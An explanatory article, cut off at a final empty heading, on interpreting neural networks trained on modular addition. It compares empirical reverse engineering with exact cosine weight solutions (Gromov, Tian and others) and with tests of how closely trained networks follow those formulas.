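# What exact weight solutions add to the interpretation of neural networks

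## Reverse engineering, exact solutions and the modular addition task

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples, and nobody decides in advance what method the finished network will use. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that method after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

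Most of this work is empirical reverse engineering. Researchers take a trained network, examine its weights and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input), intervene on both, and infer an algorithm. For a few tasks, they can also write down an exact weight solution, a formula that gives every weight of a network and from which they can derive its behaviour on paper. The best studied of these tasks is modular addition. Researchers have used both methods on it for several years, so it is a good case for asking what a formula provides that inspection does not.

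### The task and the network

Modular addition takes two whole numbers n and m between 0 and p − 1 and returns the remainder of n + m after division by p. It works like adding hours on a clock, where p = 12 and 8 + 6 gives 2. Experiments usually set p to a prime such as 59, 97 or 113. There are p² possible inputs, or 12,769 for p = 113, so a researcher can run the network on all of them and measure its accuracy exactly.

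Each number n is given to the network as a one-hot vector with p entries, all 0 except for a 1 in the position for n. This encoding contains no information about the order of the numbers, such as the fact that 7 is next to 8.

The simplest network for the task has two layers of weights with a row of hidden neurons between them. Because each input vector contains a single 1, the first-layer weights of hidden neuron i amount to two lookup tables, u_i(n) for the first number and v_i(m) for the second. The neuron adds the two values it finds there and applies an activation function σ, a fixed nonlinear function. Common choices are squaring and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer then gives each candidate answer q a score, called a logit:

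logit(q) = Σ_i w_i(q) · σ(u_i(n) + v_i(m))

The network's answer is the q with the highest logit. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, so a network with a positive margin on every pair makes no mistakes. The activation function is necessary because without it each logit would be a function of n plus a function of m, and logits of that form can't give the correct answer for every pair.

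In trained networks, the lookup tables often look like waves. A cosine-shaped weight pattern has the form cos(2πkn/p + φ), where the frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave makes over the numbers 0 to p − 1 and the phase φ sets where it starts. Waves suit the task because they wrap around as remainders do. For a prime p, cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p) reaches its maximum of 1 only when q is the right answer. With a single frequency, the margin is small. When p = 113, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets about 0.998. Adding waves of several frequencies widens the margin because they all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

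Networks that learn modular addition often show grokking. They reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs early, but their accuracy on unseen pairs stays poor until much later, when it climbs abruptly to nearly 100%.

### Reverse engineering a small transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what happens inside a network during that delay. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. In addition to hidden neurons, a transformer has an attention step that moves information between input positions. Their network had 512 hidden neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the table for p = 113. It generalised after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

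Nanda and colleagues then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. The weights that read in the numbers had appreciable size at only six of the 56 available frequencies, whereas a random pattern would spread over all of them. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of the six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights from the hidden neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of their total size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. Nanda and colleagues inferred that the network turns each number into angles, combines the angles through trigonometric identities, and scores each q by a weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p), one for each frequency k. That sum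 reproduced 95% of the variance in the logits.

A pattern can be present in the weights but have little effect, as with the sixth frequency here. Nanda and colleagues tested which patterns mattered by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network and measuring what changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions of hidden-layer activity that correspond to the five sines and five cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

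Activation patching is a related technique in which a researcher copies an internal activation from one run into another. For example, one could run a network on 3 + 5 and on 9 + 5, copy a neuron's activation from the second run into the first, and see how far the output moves from 8 towards 14. Patching gives evidence about what information a component carries, while ablation shows whether the network needs that component.

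The case is strong because the inspection and the interventions agree, but it left gaps. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that Nanda and colleagues described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how its ReLU neurons turn one into the other. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not predict when test accuracy would suddenly jump. They found that the loss computed from the five frequencies alone starts to fall well before the jump, so the mechanism forms gradually, but they had to read those frequencies off the finished network.

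### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, and reports a second algorithm, the "pizza". Both start by placing every number on a circle. The clock adds the two inputs' angles, which requires multiplying their coordinates, and its logit for frequency k is cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p). The pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and finds the answer from the line through that point and the centre. This needs only an absolute value, and the resulting logit is the clock's multiplied by |cos(πk(n − m)/p)|.

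The extra factor makes the difference testable, because a pizza network should score the right answer highly when the two inputs are close together on the circle and nearly fail when they are opposite each other, since their midpoint is then near the centre. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with constant attention and isolated its circles one at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

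Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both clock and pizza networks as running an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published, focusing on frequency groups, the sets of hidden neurons that share one frequency. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, two coordinates captured more than 99% of the variation in what a group receives, and the inputs formed the same disc. They conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in practice.

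Part of this disagreement is about how much two networks must share before they count as running the same algorithm, which no measurement will settle. But the disagreement also shows a weakness of inspection, because competent researchers examined the same trained models and reached opposite conclusions, and neither group had an independently known answer to check against.

### Three results that go by the name "exact"

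Researchers use "exact", "analytic" and "closed-form" for results that support quite different claims. It helps to give each its own name.

A constructed solution is a set of weights that someone writes down and proves to solve the task. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave the first one for modular addition, a cosine formula for a network whose neurons square their input. Its errors shrink as the hidden layer grows. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for ReLU neurons, in which the probability of a correct answer tends to 1. Such a proof shows that the architecture can do the task in this way, but not that a trained network does, because other weights can also solve the task. For example, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, construct a network that fits the entire addition table without concentrating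 its weights on a few frequencies.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a valid construction that differs from what training produces. Swaroop proves that cosine weights solve the ReLU version of the task as the hidden layer grows. But the ReLU networks trained in the paper, with p = 97 and 256 hidden neurons, had first-layer weights close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. The trained networks still partly matched the construction. In the neurons with a clear wave pattern, the phase of the output weights was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, as in Gromov's formula.

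A fitted formula is an equation that a trained network's weights follow to within a measured error. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on p = 23 and found that each neuron's weights lay almost perfectly on a cosine. This kind of measurement is evidence only about the networks measured. Swaroop's networks also used ReLU, but their weights followed square waves, so ReLU alone cannot account for the shape of the wave. The two set-ups differ in the modulus, the share of the table used for training, and whether both inputs pass through the same first-layer weights. A good fit for one part of a network may also be weak evidence about the rest. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match between a neuron in a trained model and the pattern that Gromov's formula predicts at frequency 11, but it shows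 the comparison only for that neuron.

A training theorem proves that training leads to weights of a given form. Morwani and colleagues proved that when the hidden layer has at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, every network with the largest possible margin for its weight size has one frequency per neuron. They did not show that training reaches such a network, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still listed a precise explanation for why these waves emerge as an open problem. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, have since proved that each neuron almost surely settles on a single frequency. Their theorem covers squaring neurons that learn from the full table under an idealised, continuous form of training.

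Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a lone ReLU neuron with random starting weights has a positive probability of ending training with its pattern spread equally over all the frequencies. In the simplest version, the neuron's output falls to zero on every input, after which training no longer changes its weights. The result shows that modular addition does not force every neuron onto one frequency in every set-up. It does not contradict the theorem for squaring neurons, and a single neuron could not solve the task anyway.

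### What a formula might add

The formulas have often come from inspecting trained networks. Gromov cites an earlier web post in which Nanda and Tom Lieberum reverse-engineered a transformer for modular addition. Morwani and colleagues aimed to explain the findings of Nanda and colleagues. He and colleagues call their central definition "primarily a formal restatement" of a pattern they had observed in trained weights. So a formula is seldom an independent check on what inspection found, and its value must come from what researchers can do with it.

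Exact weight solutions have four potential uses. First, researchers can test an interpretability method on a network whose mechanism is known because someone wrote it down, and check the result against that ground truth, which was missing from the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms. A constructed solution is enough for this. Second, exact solutions set a stricter standard of completeness. The account by Nanda and colleagues left 79 of the 512 neurons outside its one-frequency description, whereas a formula for every weight leaves no part unexplained, provided that the trained network really follows it. Third, a formula may shorten proofs, guaranteeing a network's accuracy with less computation than running every input. Fourth, a training theorem could predict the outcome of future training runs, which neither a construction nor a good fit can do alone.

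*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares mechanistic interpretability to biology and the mathematical theory of training to physics, which built much of its understanding on solvable cases such as the hydrogen atom. Modular addition may be too convenient a case to generalise from, because raising n by one always moves the answer one step round the circle, whatever m is, and waves naturally describe that kind of symmetry. Gromov's network could also learn modular multiplication, but he had no formula for that task. Most of what people want networks to do, especially with language, has no symmetry this simple, and it is unclear how much of the exactness would remain without one.

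## How a formula for the weights solves modular addition

Gromov's solution is for the two-layer network with squaring neurons. Each hidden neuron has one frequency k and three phases: α for the first input, β for the second and γ for the output. Its weights are

u(n) = cos(2πkn/p + α)

v(m) = cos(2πkm/p + β)

w(q) = cos(2πkq/p + γ)

Once someone has chosen the frequencies and phases, these three lines fix every weight in the network. The rest is trigonometry.

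### What one neuron computes

Write A, B and C for the three angles, so that the neuron's weights are cos A, cos B and cos C. The neuron adds the first two and squares the sum:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The last two terms come from the product 2 cos A cos B, and cos(A + B) depends on n and m only through their sum.

The neuron then multiplies the result by its output weight, cos C. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum. So each of the four cosines above splits into two waves, the 1 becomes cos C, and the neuron adds nine waves to logit q. One of them is

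½ cos(A + B − C) = ½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p + α + β − γ)

Apart from the shift α + β − γ, this is the wave that peaks at the right answer. A non-zero shift moves the peak, and if the shift differs from neuron to neuron, the waves tend to cancel each other. Gromov removes the shift with a phase constraint, γ = α + β, which sets the output phase to the sum of the two input phases. The other eight waves each still contain some combination of α and β. In the table, "size" is the number in front of the cosine, and the last column is for an example below.

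| Wave in | Size | Remaining phase | Turn per neuron in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| n + m − q (wanted) | ½ | 0 | 0° |
| n + m + q | ½ | 2α + 2β | 240° |
| n − m − q | ½ | −2β | 240° |
| n − m + q | ½ | 2α | 120° |
| 2n − q | ¼ | α − β | 180° |
| 2n + q | ¼ | 3α + β | 60° |
| 2m − q | ¼ | β − α | 180° |
| 2m + q | ¼ | α + 3β | 60° |
| q alone | 1 | α + β | 300° |

### Adding many neurons with random phases

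The sum of the wanted waves is high at the right answer and equally low at every wrong one. For odd p there are (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, and the sum of cos(2πks/p) over all of them is (p − 1)/2 when s is a multiple of p and −½ for every other s. With s = n + m − q, this sum is, apart from a constant shift and a scale factor, an indicator function that equals 1 when q is the right answer and 0 otherwise.

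Gromov draws α and β at random for each neuron to get rid of the other eight waves. The unwanted waves then have random phases and mostly cancel, while the wanted ones are all in phase. In a network of N neurons, the wanted waves contribute N/2 to the correct logit, and the unwanted ones give each logit a random error with a standard deviation of about √N. With 100 neurons, the contribution is 50 and the error is about 10. With 10,000 neurons, the contribution is 5,000 and the error is about 100.

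So the cancellation is only approximate at any finite width. Even with an error of 10 against 50, one unlucky combination can produce a mistake, because the right answer must score higher than p − 1 wrong answers on each of p² input pairs.

A wider network has more copies of the same features. For p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, and a network with 5,000 neurons uses the same 48 as one with 500, but with about ten times as many copies of each. These copies have different phases, and having more of them improves the cancellation. Trained networks reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the random-phase formula, since training can adjust the phases.

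The same weights work with several other activation functions, though Gromov had only numerical evidence for this. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves it for ReLU by averaging over neurons. Each neuron contributes between −2 and 2 to a logit, so the average contribution approaches its expected value as the layer widens. Swaroop also calculates the expected margin and its variance for idealised ReLU networks, including versions built from square waves, to measure how large the signal is relative to the noise.

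He and colleagues explain why the choice of activation matters little. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|. The x term cancels across phases, and |x| behaves much like a square because it gives the same output for x and −x. An odd function such as x³ never produces a wave in n + m. When they replaced ReLU with squaring in a trained network for p = 23, accuracy stayed at 100%, but with cubing it fell to 3.6%, about what guessing would give.

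### Twelve neurons that add modulo 5

Random phases aren't necessary. With evenly spaced ones, the unwanted waves cancel exactly in a small network. Take p = 5, so that the frequencies are k = 1 and k = 2, and give each frequency six neurons, numbered t = 0 to 5, with phases

α = πt/3, β = 4πt/3, γ = 5πt/3

The phase constraint holds because 1 + 4 = 5. From one neuron to the next, α turns by 60° and β by 240°. The last column of the table shows how far each wave's remaining phase turns as a result, after dropping full circles. For example, 3α + β turns by 180° + 240° = 420°, which is the same as 60°.

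None of the eight unwanted waves has a turn of zero. A turn of 60° or 300° places the six neurons at six evenly spaced points on the circle. A turn of 120° or 240° places them at three evenly spaced points, with two neurons at each, and a turn of 180° places them at two opposite points, with three at each. Cosines at evenly spaced points around a circle sum to zero, so every unwanted wave cancels for every n, m and q. With five or fewer neurons at evenly spaced phases, at least one unwanted wave always remains.

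Only the wanted wave remains, and for each frequency k, six neurons at half strength add up to 3 cos(2πk(n + m − q)/5). At the right answer, the cosines for both frequencies are 1, so the logit is 3 + 3 = 6. At any wrong answer, one cosine is cos 72° ≈ 0.309 and the other is cos 144° ≈ −0.809, which sum to exactly −½, so the logit is −1.5. For 3 + 4, the logits for the answers 0 to 4 are −1.5, −1.5, 6, −1.5 and −1.5. The margin between the right answer and every wrong one is 7.5 on all 25 input pairs.

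This network belongs to a family of solutions that *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) derives for every odd p. These solutions have six neurons per frequency, or 3(p − 1) in total, and need no approximation about width. For even p, Tian adds two neurons for the one extra frequency, p/2. Tian builds small groups of neurons that each cancel some of the unwanted waves, then combines the groups so that all the unwanted waves cancel.

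Tian also found a slightly smaller exact solution. Four neurons can cancel every unwanted wave except the one in q alone, which raises or lowers each answer's score by a fixed amount, whatever the inputs. A single group of six neurons with adjusted output weights can offset that wave for the whole network, so every other frequency needs only four neurons. The total is 2p neurons, or 10 for p = 5. Tian also gives a much larger network that memorises the table, with one neuron for each of the p² input pairs. Its weights also come from an exact formula, so an exact solution isn't necessarily small.

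Doubling every weight multiplies every logit by eight, so a margin of 7.5 means little on its own. Morwani and colleagues measure the margin relative to weight size by dividing it by the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. They proved that the largest possible value is √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)), or about 0.0304 for p = 5. In the twelve-neuron network, the squares of each neuron's 15 weights sum to 7.5, and the relative margin is exactly this maximum. Morwani and colleagues' own example of an optimal network needs 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 16 here. They also proved that every optimal network obeys the phase constraint γ = α + β, which Gromov had introduced as the simplest choice.

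### The flawed indicator

So far, each input has had its own lookup table, with its own phase. Many networks, including those of He and colleagues, use one table for both inputs. Then α = β, and the phase constraint becomes γ = 2α.

This changes two rows of the table. The waves in 2n − q and 2m − q have remaining phases α − β and β − α, which are now both zero. They line up across neurons just as the wanted wave does, at half its size, and no choice of phases will cancel them. The other six still disappear if the phases are balanced. With N neurons per frequency, all frequencies present and weights of size 1, the logit for q is

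(N/2) · [−1 + (p/2) · 1(q = n + m) + (p/4) · 1(q = 2n) + (p/4) · 1(q = 2m)]

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true modulo p and 0 if it is false. He and colleagues call this a "flawed indicator". It has the right peak at n + m and two spurious peaks, half as high, at 2n and 2m.

The effect of sharing one table between both inputs can be seen with p = 5 and three neurons per frequency, with α at 0°, 120° and 240°. For 1 + 2, the correct answer is 3 and the spurious peaks are at 2 and 4. The logits for the answers 0 to 4 are −1.5, −1.5, 0.375, 2.25 and 0.375, so the network is still right, with a margin of 1.875. In general, with N neurons per frequency, the margin is Np/8 when the inputs n and m differ, half the Np/4 possible with separate tables and the same number of neurons. When n = m, the margin is larger because all three peaks coincide.

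The spurious peaks reflect the same weakness seen in the "pizza" networks of Zhong and colleagues, whose output nearly vanishes when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. With a shared table, every neuron of frequency k has the factor cos²(πk(n − m)/p), the square of the factor in the pizza formula, so all neurons in a frequency group respond weakly to the same input pairs. With separate phases, different neurons respond weakly to different pairs, and these weaknesses average out.

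### What can be worked out on paper

With six neurons per frequency and separate tables, the margin is 3p/2 on every input pair, for any p. For p = 113, we can therefore calculate without running the network that its 336 neurons give a margin of 169.5 on all 12,769 pairs. He and colleagues use the margin to bound the error in the network's probabilities. When a network converts its logits into probabilities in the standard way, the total error is at most p × e^(−margin). For p = 113, a margin of 14 is enough to keep the error below 0.01%.

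Under the formula, each neuron adds ½ to the correct logit through the wanted wave, but it also adds eight unwanted waves that only the rest of its group can cancel. Deleting all six neurons of frequency 1 from the twelve-neuron network lowers the margin from 7.5 to about 2.07 on every input. Deleting only the neuron with k = 1 and t = 0 lowers the margin for 0 + 0 to about 0.26. Removing that one neuron does more damage on this input than removing all six, because the unwanted waves of the other five no longer cancel. All 25 answers remain right in both cases, and would after the loss of any other single neuron, so someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that none of the neurons mattered.

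One can predict the effects of other edits in the same way. Subtracting 2πk/p from every neuron's output phase moves the peak by one place, so the network returns n + m + 1 with its margin unchanged. Adding 180° to every output phase reverses the sign of every logit, so the right answer gets the lowest score.

He and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out frequencies or phases in constructed networks with 128 neurons. With every frequency present and the phases spread around the full circle, the loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. It rose to 0.029 with four frequencies and 1.64 with one. Keeping every frequency but confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised it to 4.82, worse than uniform guessing (3.14 for p = 23). Poorly spread phases can therefore do more harm than missing frequencies, as expected if the phases mainly serve to cancel unwanted waves.

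Such predictions are less reliable in trained networks. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. The networks learned the rule but also memorised the wrong labels. Using the formula as a guide, Doshi and colleagues ranked the neurons by how strongly a single frequency dominated their weights. When they deleted the least wave-like neurons first, accuracy on the wrong labels fell while test accuracy stayed high. Deleting the most wave-like ones first reduced test accuracy. But in networks trained with little or no weight decay (a pressure towards small weights), the less wave-like neurons also helped to cancel the unwanted waves, which the wave-like neurons do by themselves in Gromov's formula.

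### Beyond addition

The derivation still holds if we replace n with any function f₁(n) and m with any function f₂(m), because n and m enter only through the lookup tables. The first-layer weights become cos(2πk f₁(n)/p + α) and cos(2πk f₂(m)/p + β), the output weights stay the same, and the network computes f₁(n) + f₂(m) modulo p. Gromov reports 100% accuracy for n² + m² modulo p.

Gromov also covers tasks that apply an invertible function F to the sum. The output weight for answer q then uses F⁻¹(q) in place of q. This method fails on some inputs for (n + m)², because every non-zero square has two square roots modulo a prime p, r and p − r, and the formula can use only one. The network answers correctly when n + m is the chosen root and fails when it is the other. For p = 97, it is right for 49 of the 97 possible sums, which matches the accuracy of about 50% that he reports.

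The formula sets that ceiling, not the architecture. Logits are linear in the output weights, so each answer can be given the sum of the weights for both its roots. Modulo 5, with the twelve neurons above, the correct logit is then at least 4.5 and no wrong logit exceeds 0, so the network gets every answer right. Training can also find solutions to problems that Gromov's formula does not fully solve. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports 100% test accuracy for networks trained on (2n + 3m)⁴ modulo 97, where each non-zero fourth power has four roots.

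The same paper gives the formula for modular multiplication that Gromov lacked. For a prime p, there is a number g whose powers run through all the non-zero remainders. Modulo 5, g can be 2, whose powers are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Writing each non-zero number as a power of g turns multiplication into addition of exponents, modulo p − 1. For example, 3 × 4 becomes 2³ × 2². The exponents add up to 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the product is 2¹ = 2. The weights are Gromov's waves with the numbers reordered by exponent, and one extra neuron handles zero.

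A network can also add more than two numbers if its activation function raises its input to the power S, where S is the number of numbers being added. However, the number of unwanted waves grows exponentially with S, and so does the number of neurons needed to suppress them.

These pieces can be combined into networks that solve tasks on which ordinary training has failed. The networks trained in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* generally failed to generalise on polynomials that don't have the form F(f₁(n) + f₂(m)), such as 2n⁴m + n²m² + 3nm³. For example, adding the term nm to (4n + m²)³ modulo 97 cut test accuracy from 100% to about 2%. A combined network can instead compute each product with a multiplication network, sharpen the output until it is nearly one-hot, and pass the results to an addition network. With 500 neurons in each multiplication network, 2,000 in the addition network, and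 all weights set by formula, the combined network computed 2n⁴m + n²m² + 3nm³ modulo 97 correctly for every pair of inputs.

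## Checking a trained network against the formula

No trained network matches a formula perfectly, so a claim that it follows one needs a measured error. For the first-layer weights of hidden neuron i, one can always write

u_i(n) = a_i · cos(2πkn/p + α_i) + r_i(n)

where a_i is the size of the wave and r_i(n) is the remainder, meaning whatever the wave leaves over. The second lookup table and the output weights split in the same way. An account is complete in this sense if it covers every weight, either through the formula or through a remainder of known size. A network with p = 97 and 256 hidden neurons has 74,496 such weights. Apart from the sizes of the waves, the formula describes them with four numbers per neuron: one frequency and three phases.

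Empirical reverse engineering does not require this bookkeeping, so an account can leave a whole component unexplained, as Nanda and colleagues did with their transformer's hidden layer. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) studied a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and updates an internal state after each. The network added modulo 113 using six frequencies. Its final state matched waves in n + m with errors between 0.3% and 1.7%, and Rangamani concluded that this gave a "complete description" of how the network solves the task. The fit is good evidence that the final state contains the right waves. But there is no formula for how the state-updating weights produce them, and Rangamani found no one-to-one match between the main components of those weights and the frequencies.

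### How much of each neuron is a single wave

The simplest check is to apply a Fourier transform to a neuron's weights and measure how much of their power (squared size) falls on one frequency. Gromov squared each Fourier component's share of the power and added up the squares, so the sum is higher when the power is more concentrated. This sum rose during training and kept rising after the network reached 100% test accuracy. It levelled off below the value for the exact solution. Gromov attributed the gap to noise in the weights, which more data and longer training reduced.

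The result of this check depends on the expected shape of the wave. Swaroop trained ReLU networks whose first-layer weights were close to square waves. A perfect square wave has only 8/π², or about 81%, of its power at its main frequency, with another 9% at three times that frequency and 3% at five times. A researcher who compared perfect square-wave weights with cosines would therefore count about 19% of the power as remainder, even if a square-wave formula gave every weight exactly. Swaroop's weights were between a cosine and a square wave. In the wider networks, the components at three and five times the main frequency were 0.22 and 0.07 times the size of the main one, compared with 0.33 and 0.20 in a true square wave.

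A small unexplained remainder can also have a large effect on the output. Yip and colleagues examined a transformer with constant attention, which Zhong and colleagues had associated with the pizza algorithm. For most of its 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 96% of the variance in the neuron's input and over 98% of the variance in its output weights. Taken alone, these single-frequency components imply the pizza formula for the logits. But the pizza formula explained only 86% of the variance in the logits, while the clock formula explained 98%.

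Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the remainder. In most neurons, the second-largest wave had twice the frequency of the largest. These smaller waves add a term to logit q proportional to

−cos(2πk(n − m)/p) · cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p)

When the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, the pizza score nearly vanishes, but the first factor here is close to +1, so the term raises the score of the right answer. When the inputs are equal, the pizza score is strongest and the term reduces it. The term accounts for a few per cent of the variance in the weights, yet it compensates for the main weakness of the pizza algorithm, and dismissing it as noise would lead to wrong predictions of the logits.

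### Whether the phases line up

A second check is whether trained networks satisfy the phase relation from Gromov's solution, γ = α + β. Gromov measured α + β − γ for the neurons of trained networks and found values clustered around zero. The cluster was tighter when the networks were trained with AdamW, which includes weight decay, than with plain gradient descent.

Yip and colleagues objected that Gromov had shown only that the weights are roughly single-frequency, and that much more evidence is needed to establish that a network uses the stated algorithm rather than another. This understates what Gromov reported, since the phase measurements are a separate check, which a set of unrelated waves would fail. But both checks look at neurons one at a time and ignore the remainder, so a network could pass them and still use a different algorithm.

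In Swaroop's experiments, networks trained with 30% of the labels wrong got only 0.40% of unseen pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Their structured neurons still obeyed the phase relation almost exactly, with a correlation of at least 0.996. Swaroop called a neuron structured if its largest wave was more than 7.5 times the average size of its Fourier components, a ratio that is 2 to 3 for random weights. The phases within a frequency group can also obey the relation without being spread well enough for the unwanted waves to cancel.

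The two checks can also give conflicting results. Swaroop trained networks that used tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and reached 99.6% accuracy. About 251 of their 256 neurons counted as structured, more than in the ReLU networks. But the correlation between γ and α + β was only 0.05, because the output phase was often off by 180°. The share of power alone would have made these networks appear to follow Gromov's formula more closely than the ReLU networks.

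Results also vary between training runs. Yip and colleagues trained 151 transformers that differed only in their random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. These networks use one lookup table for both inputs, so the phase relation becomes γ = 2α. Of the 100 networks, 78 followed this relation closely at every main frequency. So only about half of the 151 runs passed both checks in this strict form, although another 27 failed the frequency check in fewer than ten neurons each.

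### Why trained networks need fewer neurons

Trained networks need less width than the formula network, which Gromov attributed to training's ability to tune each phase. He plotted the Fourier transform of the score for the answer 6 in both networks. In the formula network, which uses random phases, the plot has faint extra peaks from unwanted waves, such as those for 2n = 6 and 2m = 6. The plot for the trained network has only the wanted peaks.

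Swaroop's results give an estimate of how much the arrangement matters. A network of 256 ReLU neurons with cosine weights and random phases was right on 97.9% of pairs. A network with the same width and wave shape, but with frequencies and phases copied from trained networks, was right on 99.96%, so the error rate fell from about 2% to 0.04%.

He et al. found a likely reason. In their trained network, the phases within each frequency group were spread almost evenly around the circle, and they stayed that way when multiplied by two, three or four. This is close to the condition that makes the unwanted waves cancel exactly in the twelve-neuron network for p = 5, a condition that random phases meet only on average.

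Gromov claims that the analytic weights and their match with trained ones establish "complete interpretability" of what the network learned. The formula explains why a network with such weights adds correctly, and it accounts for the role of every layer, which earlier work had not done. However, the phases in the formula are random, unlike those in a trained network. To describe a particular trained network, a researcher has to read the frequencies and phases off its weights and measure how much the formula leaves unexplained. The claim is therefore better supported for the general method than for any one network.

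### Replacing the learned weights

A more demanding test is to build the idealised network and run it. For each neuron, Swaroop kept only the main frequency and the three phases, then replaced every weight with an ideal wave of size 1. Swaroop also set the biases (the constants added to each neuron's input) to zero. The table gives average accuracy on unseen pairs over 15 random seeds.

| Network | As trained | Square waves in, cosines out | Cosines throughout |
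|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.92% | 99.96% |
| Correct labels, just after memorising the training pairs | 0.00% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| 30% wrong labels, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% | 94.3% |

Swaroop concludes that the algorithm is already largely present when the network has only memorised its training pairs, and that grokking sharpens it. Applying the procedure to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1 in 97, the same as guessing, so the frequencies and phases of the trained networks must have contained the necessary information.

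But an idealised network that is right 95.8% of the time poorly describes a network that is right 0.40% of the time, since the two must disagree on at least 95% of the pairs. Two other results suggest that the procedure repairs the mechanism as well as revealing it. First, none of the ReLU neurons counted as structured just after memorisation, but the procedure still takes whichever frequency is strongest, even if only slightly, and discards the rest. Second, when Swaroop made the idealised network more like the real one by keeping the learned wave sizes and biases, the accuracy recovered at that stage with correct labels fell from 85% to 55%.

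For networks trained to the end on correct labels, replacing the learned weights with ideal waves changes accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the ideal waves could well be the network's own mechanism. But accuracy is a coarse measure here, since cosines did slightly better than square waves even though the learned weights were closer to square waves. Comparing the logits of the original and modified networks, or checking whether they make the same mistakes, would be a stricter test.

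Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used a less invasive version of the test. They trained ReLU networks for p = 113 on half of the addition table, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. For each neuron, they kept only the strongest frequency in the output weights and the same frequency in the input weights, without changing the size or phase of either wave. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the filtered network got nearly every test pair right. A network built from everything the filter had removed still reproduced much of the memorised noise but did poorly on the test pairs.

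Liu and Lu also tested the remainder, so their result supports the more specific conclusion that the main waves carry the rule and the remainder carries most of the memorised labels. The result also makes it less likely that the rule came from idealising the weights. However, the filtered network still differs from the original. ReLU acts on the main wave and the remainder together, so the outputs of the two partial networks don't add up to the full network's output. Filtering also improved test accuracy in networks trained on correct labels, so it removed errors that those networks made.

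A replacement test can also fail for a network that works. Swaroop's procedure reduced the tanh networks from 99.6% accuracy to 0.8%, probably because the idealised network has zero biases. Without a bias, tanh is an odd function like x³, so it can't produce a wave in n + m. A bias makes that wave possible by shifting the neuron to a curved part of tanh. The direction of the curve depends on the sign of the bias, which would also explain why some output phases were off by 180°. If so, the idealised network left out biases that the tanh networks need, and a formula that includes them might fit those networks well.

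Removing single frequencies is a weaker test than replacement. When Rangamani removed any one of the recurrent network's six frequencies from its output layer, accuracy stayed at 99.4% or higher. Removing three together reduced it to 87.3%, four to 28.3%, and all six to chance. Each frequency looked dispensable individually because the others still gave the right answer the highest score. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used a better design for removal tests, ranking frequencies by their power in the first-layer weights, removing or keeping several at a time, and comparing the effect with that of removing or keeping random ones.

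### Putting a limit on the remainder

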